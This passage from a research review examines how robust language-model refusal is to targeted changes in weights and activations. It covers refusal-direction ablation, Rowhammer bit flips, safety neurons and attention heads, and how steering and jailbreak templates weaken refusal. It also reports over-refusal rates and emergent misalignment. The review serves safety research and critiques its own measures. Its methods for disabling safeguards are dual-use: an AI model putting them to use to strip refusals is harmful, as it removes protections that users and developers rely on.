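# How robust refusal is to targeted changes in a model's weights and activations

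## What refusal, weights, activations and bit flips are

A language model refuses when it declines a request that its developer trained it to treat as harmful. For example, a chat model asked for help with a crime will typically reply that it can't assist. Many commercial services add separate filters, but refusal itself comes from the model's weights, the same billions of stored numbers that let it write an email or repair a program. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. While processing an input, the model also computes temporary numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next.

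Several research groups have traced refusal to a small part of a model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues switched off refusal in 13 open chat models by erasing one pattern from the activations (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). Yu, Huang and colleagues isolated sets of components that make up less than 1% of a model's parameters and can produce refusals on their own (*SafeEvo*, 2026). These results raise the question of whether a safety behavior that depends on a small part of a model is also easy to break.

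A behavior that depends on a small part of a model is not necessarily easy to break. The part may have backups. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search on the same model, they found several working sets that shared on average only about a quarter of their components. An attacker may also be unable to reach the part, or may find it so entangled with ordinary language that breaking it breaks everything else too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behavior, partly because other components can compensate for a damaged one. Conversely, a behavior spread across a whole model could still fail from a single error if the error were large enough to swamp everything computed after it.

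### From text to activations

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of a few dozen layers. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it. The running total is the residual stream, which Barez and colleagues describe as a shared channel through which all the components communicate. If h(n) stands for the residual stream after layer n, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

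h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The stream at any depth is therefore the token's original list plus everything the layers so far have added. This lets researchers ask how much any one component contributed to a refusal. It also means that a wildly wrong contribution from an early layer stays in the sum and becomes part of the input to every later layer.

The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, using many attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from each position available to it. It converts the matches into proportions that add up to one and uses them to blend information from those positions. This lets a head carry information about the word that made a request dangerous forward to the end of the request.

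The feed-forward part (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) handles one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a matrix of weights to get a longer list, passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so switching off one that matters for refusal may disturb something else. This is one reason researchers also look for directions, which are particular combinations of many activations. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing may be only one of several structures inside the model that do so.

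After the last layer, the model converts the final position's numbers into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A refusal is a run of ordinary tokens, not a separate mode or an error message. It often starts with something like "I'm sorry", and it occurs when those tokens come out more probable than the start of an answer.

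### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Refusal comes mainly from post-training, the shorter stages that follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model imitates example answers, some of which are refusals of harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training set with about 5% refusal examples is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

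Models refuse some harmful queries even before post-training, which suggests that post-training strengthens an existing tendency. Yu and colleagues tested three models that had been through pretraining only. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of harmful queries, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. Their small sets of components, run alone, refused 100%, and the models without those components refused none. However, that test contained only harmful queries, so a network that refused everything would also have scored 100%.

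How much post-training strengthens refusal depends heavily on the method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, applied three post-training methods to the same pretrained models. Before post-training, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of a set of 420 test prompts. Plain supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 34.3%, fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning to 6.7%, and a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers to 1.2%. (The preference method used a differently composed training set, so the method was not the only thing that changed.) Refusals of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous rose from 6.0% to 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4%, in the same order, so a model can look safe partly because it refuses too much.

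Refusal is also becoming less clear-cut. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5. The older approach rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. The newer one multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward and a curt refusal gets little. A model trained this way may explain a subject in general terms but leave out the dangerous specifics, which is neither compliance nor refusal in the old sense. Arditi and colleagues experimented on open chat models from 2024 or earlier, which mostly just decline.

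### How memory stores a weight

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, commonly 16 for large language models. *PRISONBREAK* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024), a study of deliberate memory errors, describes the standard half-precision layout: one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the mantissa. This layout works like scientific notation with powers of two, where the mantissa gives the digits and the exponent sets the scale.

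Take the weight −1.75 × 2⁻⁴, or about −0.109. Its exponent bits are 01011, which is 11 in binary, and the format subtracts a fixed 15 to get −4. Its mantissa bits record the part after the leading 1, here one half plus one quarter. A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, whether by accident or by design, and its effect depends on where it lands:

| | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Value |
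|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 1 | 01011 | 1100000000 | −1.75 × 2⁻⁴ ≈ −0.109 |
| After a flip in the mantissa | 1 | 01011 | 1110000000 | −1.875 × 2⁻⁴ ≈ −0.117 |
| After a flip of the top exponent bit | 1 | 11011 | 1100000000 | −1.75 × 2¹² = −7168 |

The mantissa flip changes the weight by about 7%, which would probably have no noticeable effect on a model with billions of weights. The exponent flip multiplies the weight by 65,536, to −7168. The model then multiplies every activation this weight applies to by this new value, and the product feeds into the rest of the computation.

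A large change to a weight doesn't necessarily help an attacker, though. It may make the model produce gibberish, or have little effect on the inputs in question. The size of the change also depends on the number format. Weights compressed to 8-bit integers have no exponent, so a flip can shift one by at most about half the format's range.

### Changes to activations, to memory and to files

Someone can alter a model's behavior from the inside in different places, such as its weights or its activations, and the place determines how long the change lasts and what that person must control.

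Activation steering changes a model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes during a run. The software running the model adds to or subtracts from these numbers at a given layer. The weights don't change, so the model runs normally once the steering stops. Steering requires control over the software that runs the model, which a customer typing into a chat window doesn't have.

Another way is to change the weights in memory. To run a model, the server copies its weights from a file into working memory, usually on a graphics processor. A bit that flips there affects every later request that uses it, from any user, until something corrects it or the server reloads the model. The file on disk is unchanged, so checking it would not reveal the flip. Coalson and colleagues study this case using Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which heavy access to one row of memory can flip bits in nearby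 rows.

Anyone who has downloaded an open model can also change the weights in its stored file. The change remains after a restart, and every copy of the edited file includes it. There may be no victim in the usual sense, because the person making the change owns the copy and wants a model that doesn't refuse.

These methods can produce the same behavior. Arditi and colleagues showed that erasing the refusal direction (the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests) during every run is mathematically equivalent to a particular edit of the weights. This is because the model's components add their outputs to the residual stream, so if no component contributes anything along a direction, there is nothing along it to erase. We can therefore learn something about weights from experiments on activations, but much less about bit flips. The equivalent edit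 makes small, coordinated adjustments to matrices throughout the model, whereas a flip changes one weight by an amount that depends on its existing bits.

### What "cheap" can mean

Papers in this area often describe refusal as easy or cheap to remove, and they don't always mean the same thing by it.

The size of a change is most often given as the number of sites changed. Coalson and colleagues needed between 5 and 25 bit flips per model, a tiny fraction of the 112 billion bits in a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. By the same measure, the edit of Arditi and colleagues is very large because it alters weights in every layer, although it is "one direction" when described in terms of activations. Even 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model is 80 million numbers. Counts of bits, neurons, directions and parameters can't be compared directly.

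Changing only a few bits can still require a lot of computation to find the right ones. For 25 flips in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, Coalson and colleagues estimated that a straightforward search would take about 177 days on one NVIDIA A40 graphics processor. They cut this to about 9 days. Arditi and colleagues changed many more sites but needed less work to find the change. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless example requests, plus a small validation set, with no gradient-based optimization and no examples of harmful answers.

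Editing a downloaded model file takes no special access, but it doesn't affect anyone else's copy. The memory attack targets a model that someone else is running, and it requires an attacker who knows the model's architecture and weights and whose program shares a graphics processor with the victim's. The hardware's error-correcting code (extra stored bits that repair small errors) must also be switched off. Coalson and colleagues found that some flips carried over between models with the same architecture and pretraining, so the attacker doesn't always need to know the exact weights.

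Finally, a change can leave the model's utility, meaning its performance on ordinary tasks, mostly intact. This matters for interpretation as much as for attackers. If a model stops refusing but does everything else as before, the experiment has shown that refusal was separable from the rest of its behavior, whereas if it also stops making sense, the experiment has shown only that the model can be broken.

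### How researchers score refusal

Most studies report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a grader judges the model to have answered. The grader is usually a program, and the rate depends heavily on which one.

The oldest way to measure refusal is to look for stock phrases. A response that contains "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" counts as a refusal, and one that contains nothing on the list counts as a success for the attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that this can greatly overstate an attack's success. They tested eight ways of getting around refusal through the prompt, on three models and 50 harmful requests. Phrase matching gave the highest success rate, 96.0%, to translating the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A language model that graded the same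 attack against a written rubric for how specific and convincing the answers were gave it the lowest, 2.7%. The researchers read the selected responses of one model and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping with it.

Altering a model's weights makes this problem worse, because a damaged model can produce nonsense, which contains no refusal phrases. In preliminary trials by Coalson and colleagues, some models began with "Sure" and then refused, and others repeated the word "sure" over and over. Checking the start of the response for refusal phrases would have missed both failures. Arditi and colleagues addressed the problem by using two scores, one for refusal phrases and one from a separate model trained to detect harmful content. An experiment on weights or activations that reports only the absence of refusal phrases deserves little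 confidence.

Better graders exist, but none is perfect. Mu (2026) compared six of them with human labels in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. One of the two test sets contained 330 non-refusing responses to jailbreak attempts, of which human labelers counted 73 as real successes. On this set, the least precise grader was right about 65% of the time when it labeled a response a success. The best grader mislabeled 3.9% of the failures as successes on this set and 5.8% on the other, which included refusals. Errors of that size hardly matter when an attack succeeds 90% of the time, but they matter a good deal when a defense is said to reduce the rate to 5%, because grading errors alone could produce that rate for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

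Poorly chosen test requests can also make results misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes an earlier evaluation that reported a success rate above 80% for requests about political activities. A high success rate means little if the requests are not really harmful, because a model has no reason to refuse them.

Results also depend on the number of attempts, because many studies count a request as answered if any one of several responses passes the grader. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues put 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, which had answered none of them on a single try. After 100 tries each, half of the requests had at least one success by the rubric grader's scoring, and about 42% did by the team's own informal reading. Since even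 an unaltered model's refusals are a matter of probability, a fair comparison gives the original and altered models the same number of tries.

The system prompt, which is the developer's instructions that precede the user's message, can also change the result. Arditi and colleagues scored an edited Llama-2 7B at 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. The prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, which scored 79.2% with it and 74.8% without it.

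Commercial developers have moved towards scoring harm directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful requests where the answer did not facilitate the harm, and an over-refusal rate on benign requests. Without a system prompt, the harmless response rate was 94.67% and the over-refusal rate was 0%. Some of the failures were responses that did refuse. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. The deliberately strict grading flagged this response, which a phrase matcher would have counted as a refusal.

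## Experiments that change activations while a model runs

By 2023, many researchers suspected that language models represent concepts as directions. The residual stream at one position consists of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If a model represents positive sentiment as a direction in that space, activations for cheerful text lie further along it than activations for gloomy text, and pushing the activations in that direction makes the output more cheerful. Refusal proved harder to control this way. Arditi and colleagues recount that Nina Panickssery, who first proposed looking for a refusal direction and later joined their study, had found one that worked on multiple-choice questions but not on longer answers.

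### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied five families of open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a refusal direction from average activations and tested it in two ways on instructions they had not used to find it.

In the removal test, the researchers erased only the part of the activations that lay along the direction, throughout the run. Before the removal, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Afterward they refused far fewer, and a separate classifier marked many of the answers as unsafe. In the addition test, the researchers pushed the activations along the direction while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused these too. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

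If a model stops refusing when the component of its activations along the direction is removed, that component was necessary for its refusals. Adding to the activations along the direction tests whether that change is sufficient to cause refusal, which it is if the model declines a harmless request.

Both conclusions are narrower than they sound. Refusal may depend on several things at once, and removing any one of them would stop it, so the removal test can't show whether there are others. The addition test shows only that adding to the activations is enough to cause refusal when the rest of the model is intact and able to turn that change into a refusal. It doesn't show that ordinary refusals begin that way.

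Neither test shows what the direction represents. The model cited danger as its reason for refusing the yoga request, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Arditi and colleagues say the meaning of their directions remains unclear and describe their work as an existence proof, not a careful study of how best to find such a direction.

Still, we learn more from these tests than we would from only reading the activations. A program may be able to sort harmful from harmless requests by their position along some direction even if the model doesn't use that direction. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take spoken requests, reports that how well a direction separates the requests is a poor guide to how much it affects refusal.

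Arditi and colleagues also studied a string of text that stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing. The string lowered activations along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, while random strings of the same length did not. This was one string and one model, but it suggests that the direction is active in ordinary refusals and not only when researchers alter activations directly.

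The removal did little other damage. Most of the altered models scored about the same as the originals on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics. Llama-3 70B, for example, went from 79.9% to 79.8% on the general-knowledge test. But scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The drop was 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

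### How many directions there are

According to the title of the 2024 paper, a single direction mediates refusal, but later researchers have disputed that there is only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions to control refusal instead of computing them from averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions in which every direction controls refusal, which they call concept cones. A concept cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative coefficients.

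Their trained directions also reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues measured therefore came from using an imprecise direction, not from a link between refusal and truthfulness.

Removing any one direction in the cone is enough to make the model answer, so a larger cone means more ways for refusal to fail. The additional directions don't act as backups that would keep the model refusing after someone removed the first one.

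It's also easy to overcount directions. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. But Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions are not always independent. Later layers mix the activations in nonlinear ways, so removing one direction can change how strongly the other appears in those layers. The team therefore looked for directions that are unaffected by interventions on the others, and still found more than one.

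Two directions can also be nearly perpendicular by chance. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of change to the activations, using an objective that didn't refer to the refusal direction. The change controlled refusal, and it moved the activations almost perpendicularly to that direction. Their introduction presents this as a sign that the structure behind safe behavior extends well beyond the refusal direction, but later in the paper they decline to draw that conclusion, with good reason. Their model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and in a space that large, the cosine between two randomly chosen directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Two changes that both control refusal can therefore be nearly perpendicular simply because neither was trained to match the other.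 Bunin and colleagues say that to show one direction is insufficient, an experiment would have to force the change towards the refusal direction and measure what is lost.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They defined this as the number beyond which extra directions improve control only slightly. They tested adding and removing directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and counted only coherent responses. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough, though different methods found different directions that worked about equally well.

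The 2024 paper was right that one direction is enough to control safety refusals in the models tested, but it does not follow that there is only one such direction, or that refusal is one-dimensional inside the model.

### Refusals for different reasons

Models also refuse harmless requests, for instance when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, and requests that treat the model as if it had a body. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

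Joad and colleagues treat these values as evidence that the directions are distinct, but the values are far above the near-zero values expected by chance. Part of the similarity may come from the experiment's design, because most of the categories shared one set of harmless requests for comparison. Suppose the average activations for two groups of refused requests and one group of harmless requests are equally far from one another. They form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the harmless average to the two refused averages are 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. A value of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence either for or against a common mechanism.

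Their steering results are more informative. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, strong steering made the model refuse at least 88% of the requests it should refuse and at least 85% of those it should answer. Rates this close to 100% are too high to distinguish one direction from another, but the two rates also rose together as the steering grew stronger. None of the directions made the models better at telling which requests to refuse. The wording of the refusals did differ between directions. The direction from requests that presuppose a body produced replies about not being human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

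To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. They found a small core of features common to all the categories and a larger number specific to one or a few categories. Pushing activations along just ten refusal features again raised both kinds of refusal, while pushing along random sets of features had a much weaker effect.

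Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, while the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Yet on a pooled set of requests the models had refused, removing the same direction made them comply with only 1.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model. Removing a direction built from all 11 categories made them comply with 69.5% to 87.1%. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the near-elimination of safety refusals unless the pool contained few safety requests, so I put less weight on the removal tests than on the steering tests.

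Wang and colleagues found a sharper divide when they told models to refuse everything, including harmless questions. Removing the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. Removing five directions taken from examples of general refusal didn't work either. It had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers less coherent. Wang and colleagues tried only three standard ways of finding the five directions, so a different set might still work. The comparison is also uneven because the safety directions came from requests alone, while the general ones came from requests and finished replies.

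Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the comparison more tightly than Joad and colleagues by writing 213 sets of four similar prompts. One prompt in each set asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about an invented person, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as a real person's private details. The other two are near-copies that the model should answer. Each refusal therefore has a matched control, so differences in topic and phrasing matter much less.

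In six models, the directions for safety refusals and for refusals due to lack of knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals from activations also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Features specific to one kind of refusal appeared mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues infer that whether a model refuses is determined before the reason for refusing. The classifier results are correlational, but they fit the common core that Joad and colleagues found. They also suggest that tampering with safety refusals could affect knowledge refusals.

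### Models that reason in writing

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. That text becomes part of the input to the answer, so it can contain reasons for refusing that a change to the activations doesn't erase. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction* on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, using 100 harmful instructions that it normally refused.

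| Written reasoning | Steering away from refusal | Harmful instructions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 0% |
| Original, kept fixed | On | 39–43% |
| None | On | 70% |
| Rewritten during steering | On | 94% |
| Taken from a steered run | Off | 48% |

The model still refused more than half of the instructions under steering when it kept its original reasoning. Deleting that reasoning made steering more effective, so the reasoning had helped sustain the refusals. The last row shows that reasoning can also weaken refusal, since the unsteered model answered almost half of the instructions when given reasoning written under steering.

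Yang and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes a model more robust to changes in activations alone. That is true in their experiment with fixed reasoning, but the condition is artificial because someone who steers a model throughout a run also steers its reasoning. The 94% in that case is about the same as in models that don't reason in writing.

The grader agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 sampled responses. The gap between 39% and 43% therefore means little, but the gaps between 43%, 70% and 94% are probably real. It isn't clear which parts of the reasoning matter. The original reasoning tended to contain ethical arguments that were missing from the steered reasoning, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether removing those arguments would change the answer. They also studied only one model.

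### Steering meant for other purposes

Developers can use steering to adjust traits that have nothing to do with refusal. They add a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited the side effects in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The traits included openness, sycophancy, claims of self-awareness, hostility to LGBTQ rights and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Li and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests, both as written and inside two simple prompt templates designed to discourage refusal.

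On the plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, the changes were much larger, up to a 57-point rise or a 50-point fall depending on the trait. In Qwen 14B, steering towards claims of self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a template raised it to 80%. Steering towards coordination with other AIs generally lowered the rate. Steering the Qwen models against LGBTQ rights made them refuse more harmful requests but also many more harmless ones, so a lower attack success rate doesn't mean a model is better at telling the two apart.

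The direction of a trait's vector predicted its effect on attack success much better than the trait's meaning did. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction tended to raise attack success, and vectors that pointed along it tended to lower attack success. With one of the templates, alignment with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B.

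Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, to test whether it was causing the changes in attack success. The average change shrank by about 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen 14B with the same template, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The removed part therefore caused some of the change, but most of the change remained without it.

The reduction is surprisingly small, given how well alignment with the refusal direction predicted the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the vectors also affect other directions involved in refusal, or that later layers recreate the removed component. Either way, this alignment is more useful for identifying risky steering vectors than for fixing them, because removing the refusal direction from a vector usually does not make it safe.

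Training a model to notice steering can also weaken refusal. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after this training, even without steering, compared with 1% before.

### Broad misalignment from a narrow task

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues tested whether steering could do the same without changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code, measured the average difference between its activations and the original's, and used that difference to steer the original.

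Steering made all six open models tested answer harmful requests more often, on both benchmarks. On one benchmark, the share of responses that were both harmful and coherent rose from 1.6% to 57.5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 2.9% to 11.2% in Gemma3-12B. The steered originals also gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned copies used to compute the difference. The Qwen2.5-32B copy gave harmful answers to 21.7% of the requests.

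Korznikov and colleagues found in 2025 that even random directions can weaken refusal, so any large disturbance might do the same. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with a model fine-tuned on secure code. Steering with that difference produced no comparable rise in the harmful rate, so the content of the narrow training evidently mattered. Steering too strongly brought the harmful rate back to zero, but only because the model had stopped making sense. Only 4 of 313 responses were coherent enough to count.

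It is less certain whether this should be called "misalignment". Betley and colleagues were mainly interested in open-ended questions, and their misaligned models could still refuse directly harmful requests. Cao and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests. Their results show that steering derived from one narrow task can weaken refusal across many kinds of request, from malware to financial advice. They are weaker evidence about whether the steered models would pursue harmful ends without being asked.

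### Open models and control of the software

All of these experiments used open models, because researchers need to read and change the activations. The largest had 72 billion parameters, and most in the 2026 studies had between 3 and 32 billion. Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for proprietary or larger models. Joad and colleagues say that models with 70 billion parameters or more may have richer or more redundant refusal mechanisms. The experiments give no direct evidence about the leading commercial models, whose developers could run the same tests but rarely publish such results.

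The experiments also require control over the software that runs the model, and the removal acts on every layer and every word. The removal's success therefore doesn't show that a small fault somewhere in the model would disable refusal.

An attacker may not need control over a model's activations if the developer is already steering the model. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this case in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. The researchers steered the models as a developer might for ordinary reasons, either to reduce needless refusals or to produce JSON, a structured data format. The simulated attacker could only send prompts and read the replies.

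The steering worked as the developer intended. In Gemma, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON outputs rose from 69% to 81%. But it also made the models easier to attack. Programs that rewrite a harmful prompt until the model complies succeeded more than 80% of the time, and nearly 99% in some cases.

Steering against refusal weakens it, as one would expect, even if the developer used only harmless examples to find the direction. The JSON result is more troubling, because the developer had no reason to expect a formatting change to affect safety. Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the first few words of the reply. Steering towards JSON makes a structured opening more likely and an apology less likely, and a model that has started to answer tends to continue.

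## Experiments that locate refusal in neurons, attention heads and weights

Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction at every layer, so their experiment doesn't show which parts of a model produce it. Localization studies look for those parts, which can be single weights, neurons, attention heads or whole layers. The sets they report have shrunk from several percent of a model in early 2024 to a tiny fraction of 1% in 2026. That could mean refusal depends on very little of the model, but the studies also differ in what they changed, how they changed it and what they counted as a refusal.

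### How a localization study works

Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, has 350,208 feed-forward neurons, too many to test every possible group of 50. Researchers therefore use example requests to score how much each component seems to matter to refusal. They then test the highest-scoring group by ablation, which means switching it off and measuring what changes. Careful researchers test on requests not used in the scoring and also measure performance on ordinary tasks.

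Removing a group of neurons or attention heads may stop a model from refusing only because it damages the model badly. The standard control is to remove the same number of random components of the same kind, preferably from the same layers. If the model still refuses, the choice of components mattered and not only their number. This control can't show that the located group is the only one that matters, because a random set of, say, 50 components is very unlikely to include another such group.

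As with directions, being able to detect harmfulness from a head's output is weak evidence that refusal depends on that head. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B chat. For more than half of the heads, the classifier separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the highest-scoring heads weakened refusal less than removing weights the team had selected by another method, for the same loss of ordinary performance.

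### The 2024 studies

In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues searched the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions. Unlike most other researchers, they call single weights "neurons". In the 7B model, removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to nearly 100%.

They also removed components of the weight matrices. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simpler matrices, each of which writes its output along one direction, and the number of these components is the matrix's rank. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 components in each matrix, or about 2.5%, severely weakened refusal. One such edit raised the attack success rate to 71% in ordinary use and left average accuracy on six standard tests unchanged at 58%.

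Editing single weights did more damage to the model's general ability. Wei and colleagues report that accuracy stayed above 50%, but guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the other three offer four. A fall from 58% to 50% would therefore lose more than a third of the model's margin over guessing. When the team removed the weights that mattered most for refusal without sparing those needed for ordinary tasks, the model stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing.

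The evidence has two other weaknesses. Wei and colleagues counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense could count as a success. They also reported results for random removal only in a separate experiment, which removed the weights that mattered least for refusal. Removing 10% of the weights at random there pushed accuracy below 50% and noticeably weakened safety. Removing 3% at random would presumably do less, so random damage probably doesn't explain the main result, but a direct comparison would have been better.

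Removing the located weights was enough to break refusal. Wei and colleagues then tried to preserve refusal by freezing those weights during further training, but this was not enough. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions raised the attack success rate to 94%, and freezing the two thirds of the weights that mattered most for refusal lowered it only to 89%. Freezing helped more when they fine-tuned on just 10 examples, lowering the rate from 53% to 23%.

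Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tried the opposite, adding safety to a model that lacked it. They made two copies each of the pretrained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, trained both to follow instructions, and gave only one additional safety training. While the copy without safety training wrote an answer, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with those of the safer copy on the same text. Replacing the activations of about 20,000 neurons, or 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, restored over 90% of the safer copy's safety performance, as scored by a model trained to rate harmfulness. Doing the same with random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

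The result is somewhat weaker on other requests. Based on the published scores, the replacement closed 81% to 102% of the gap between the two copies on the main test set, and 71% to 82% on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

The safer copy computes each activation from everything earlier in its network, so the transplanted activations include the results of computation by other neurons. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 5% of the neurons recognize harm on their own. About 15,000 of these neurons also ranked among the most important for helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues gave these shared neurons the activations of a copy trained to be helpful, the safety-trained models became more helpful and less safe.

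Experiments on attention heads altered a much smaller share of the parameters. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) raised the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B chat from 4% to 64% by altering one head, which holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters. The rate rose from 27% to 55% in Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on the same pretrained Llama 2. The team chose a head separately for each request to get these figures, but one head chosen for a whole set of requests did about as well in Llama 2. As a more thorough control than a random sample, they also altered each of Llama 2's 1,024 heads individually and found that most made almost no difference.

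The effect of altering a head depended on the method. One method flattened the head's attention, so that it blended all the preceding text equally instead of picking out relevant words. The other shrank the head's output almost to zero. When the team chose heads for whole sets of requests, flattening raised the attack success rate by an average of 68 percentage points on one set and 63 on another, while shrinking raised it by 2 and 0 points. Shrinking had more effect when the team chose heads separately for each request, raising the rate by an average of 22 and 30 points. The two methods also produced very different lists of the ten most important heads.

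Zhou and colleagues infer that these heads extract information about harm, and that other parts of the model can make up for a missing output. But a flattened head still adds an incorrect signal to the residual stream, so the experiment may instead show that a misleading signal from one head can disrupt refusal, rather than that refusal depends on that head.

### Smaller sets in 2026

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, measured a refusal signal before the model writes its first word. The signal is the average score the model gives to typical refusal openings, such as "Sorry", minus the average score it gives to typical compliant ones, such as "Sure". In three model families, the sign of the signal matched whether the model went on to refuse or comply for 94% to 100% of harmful requests.

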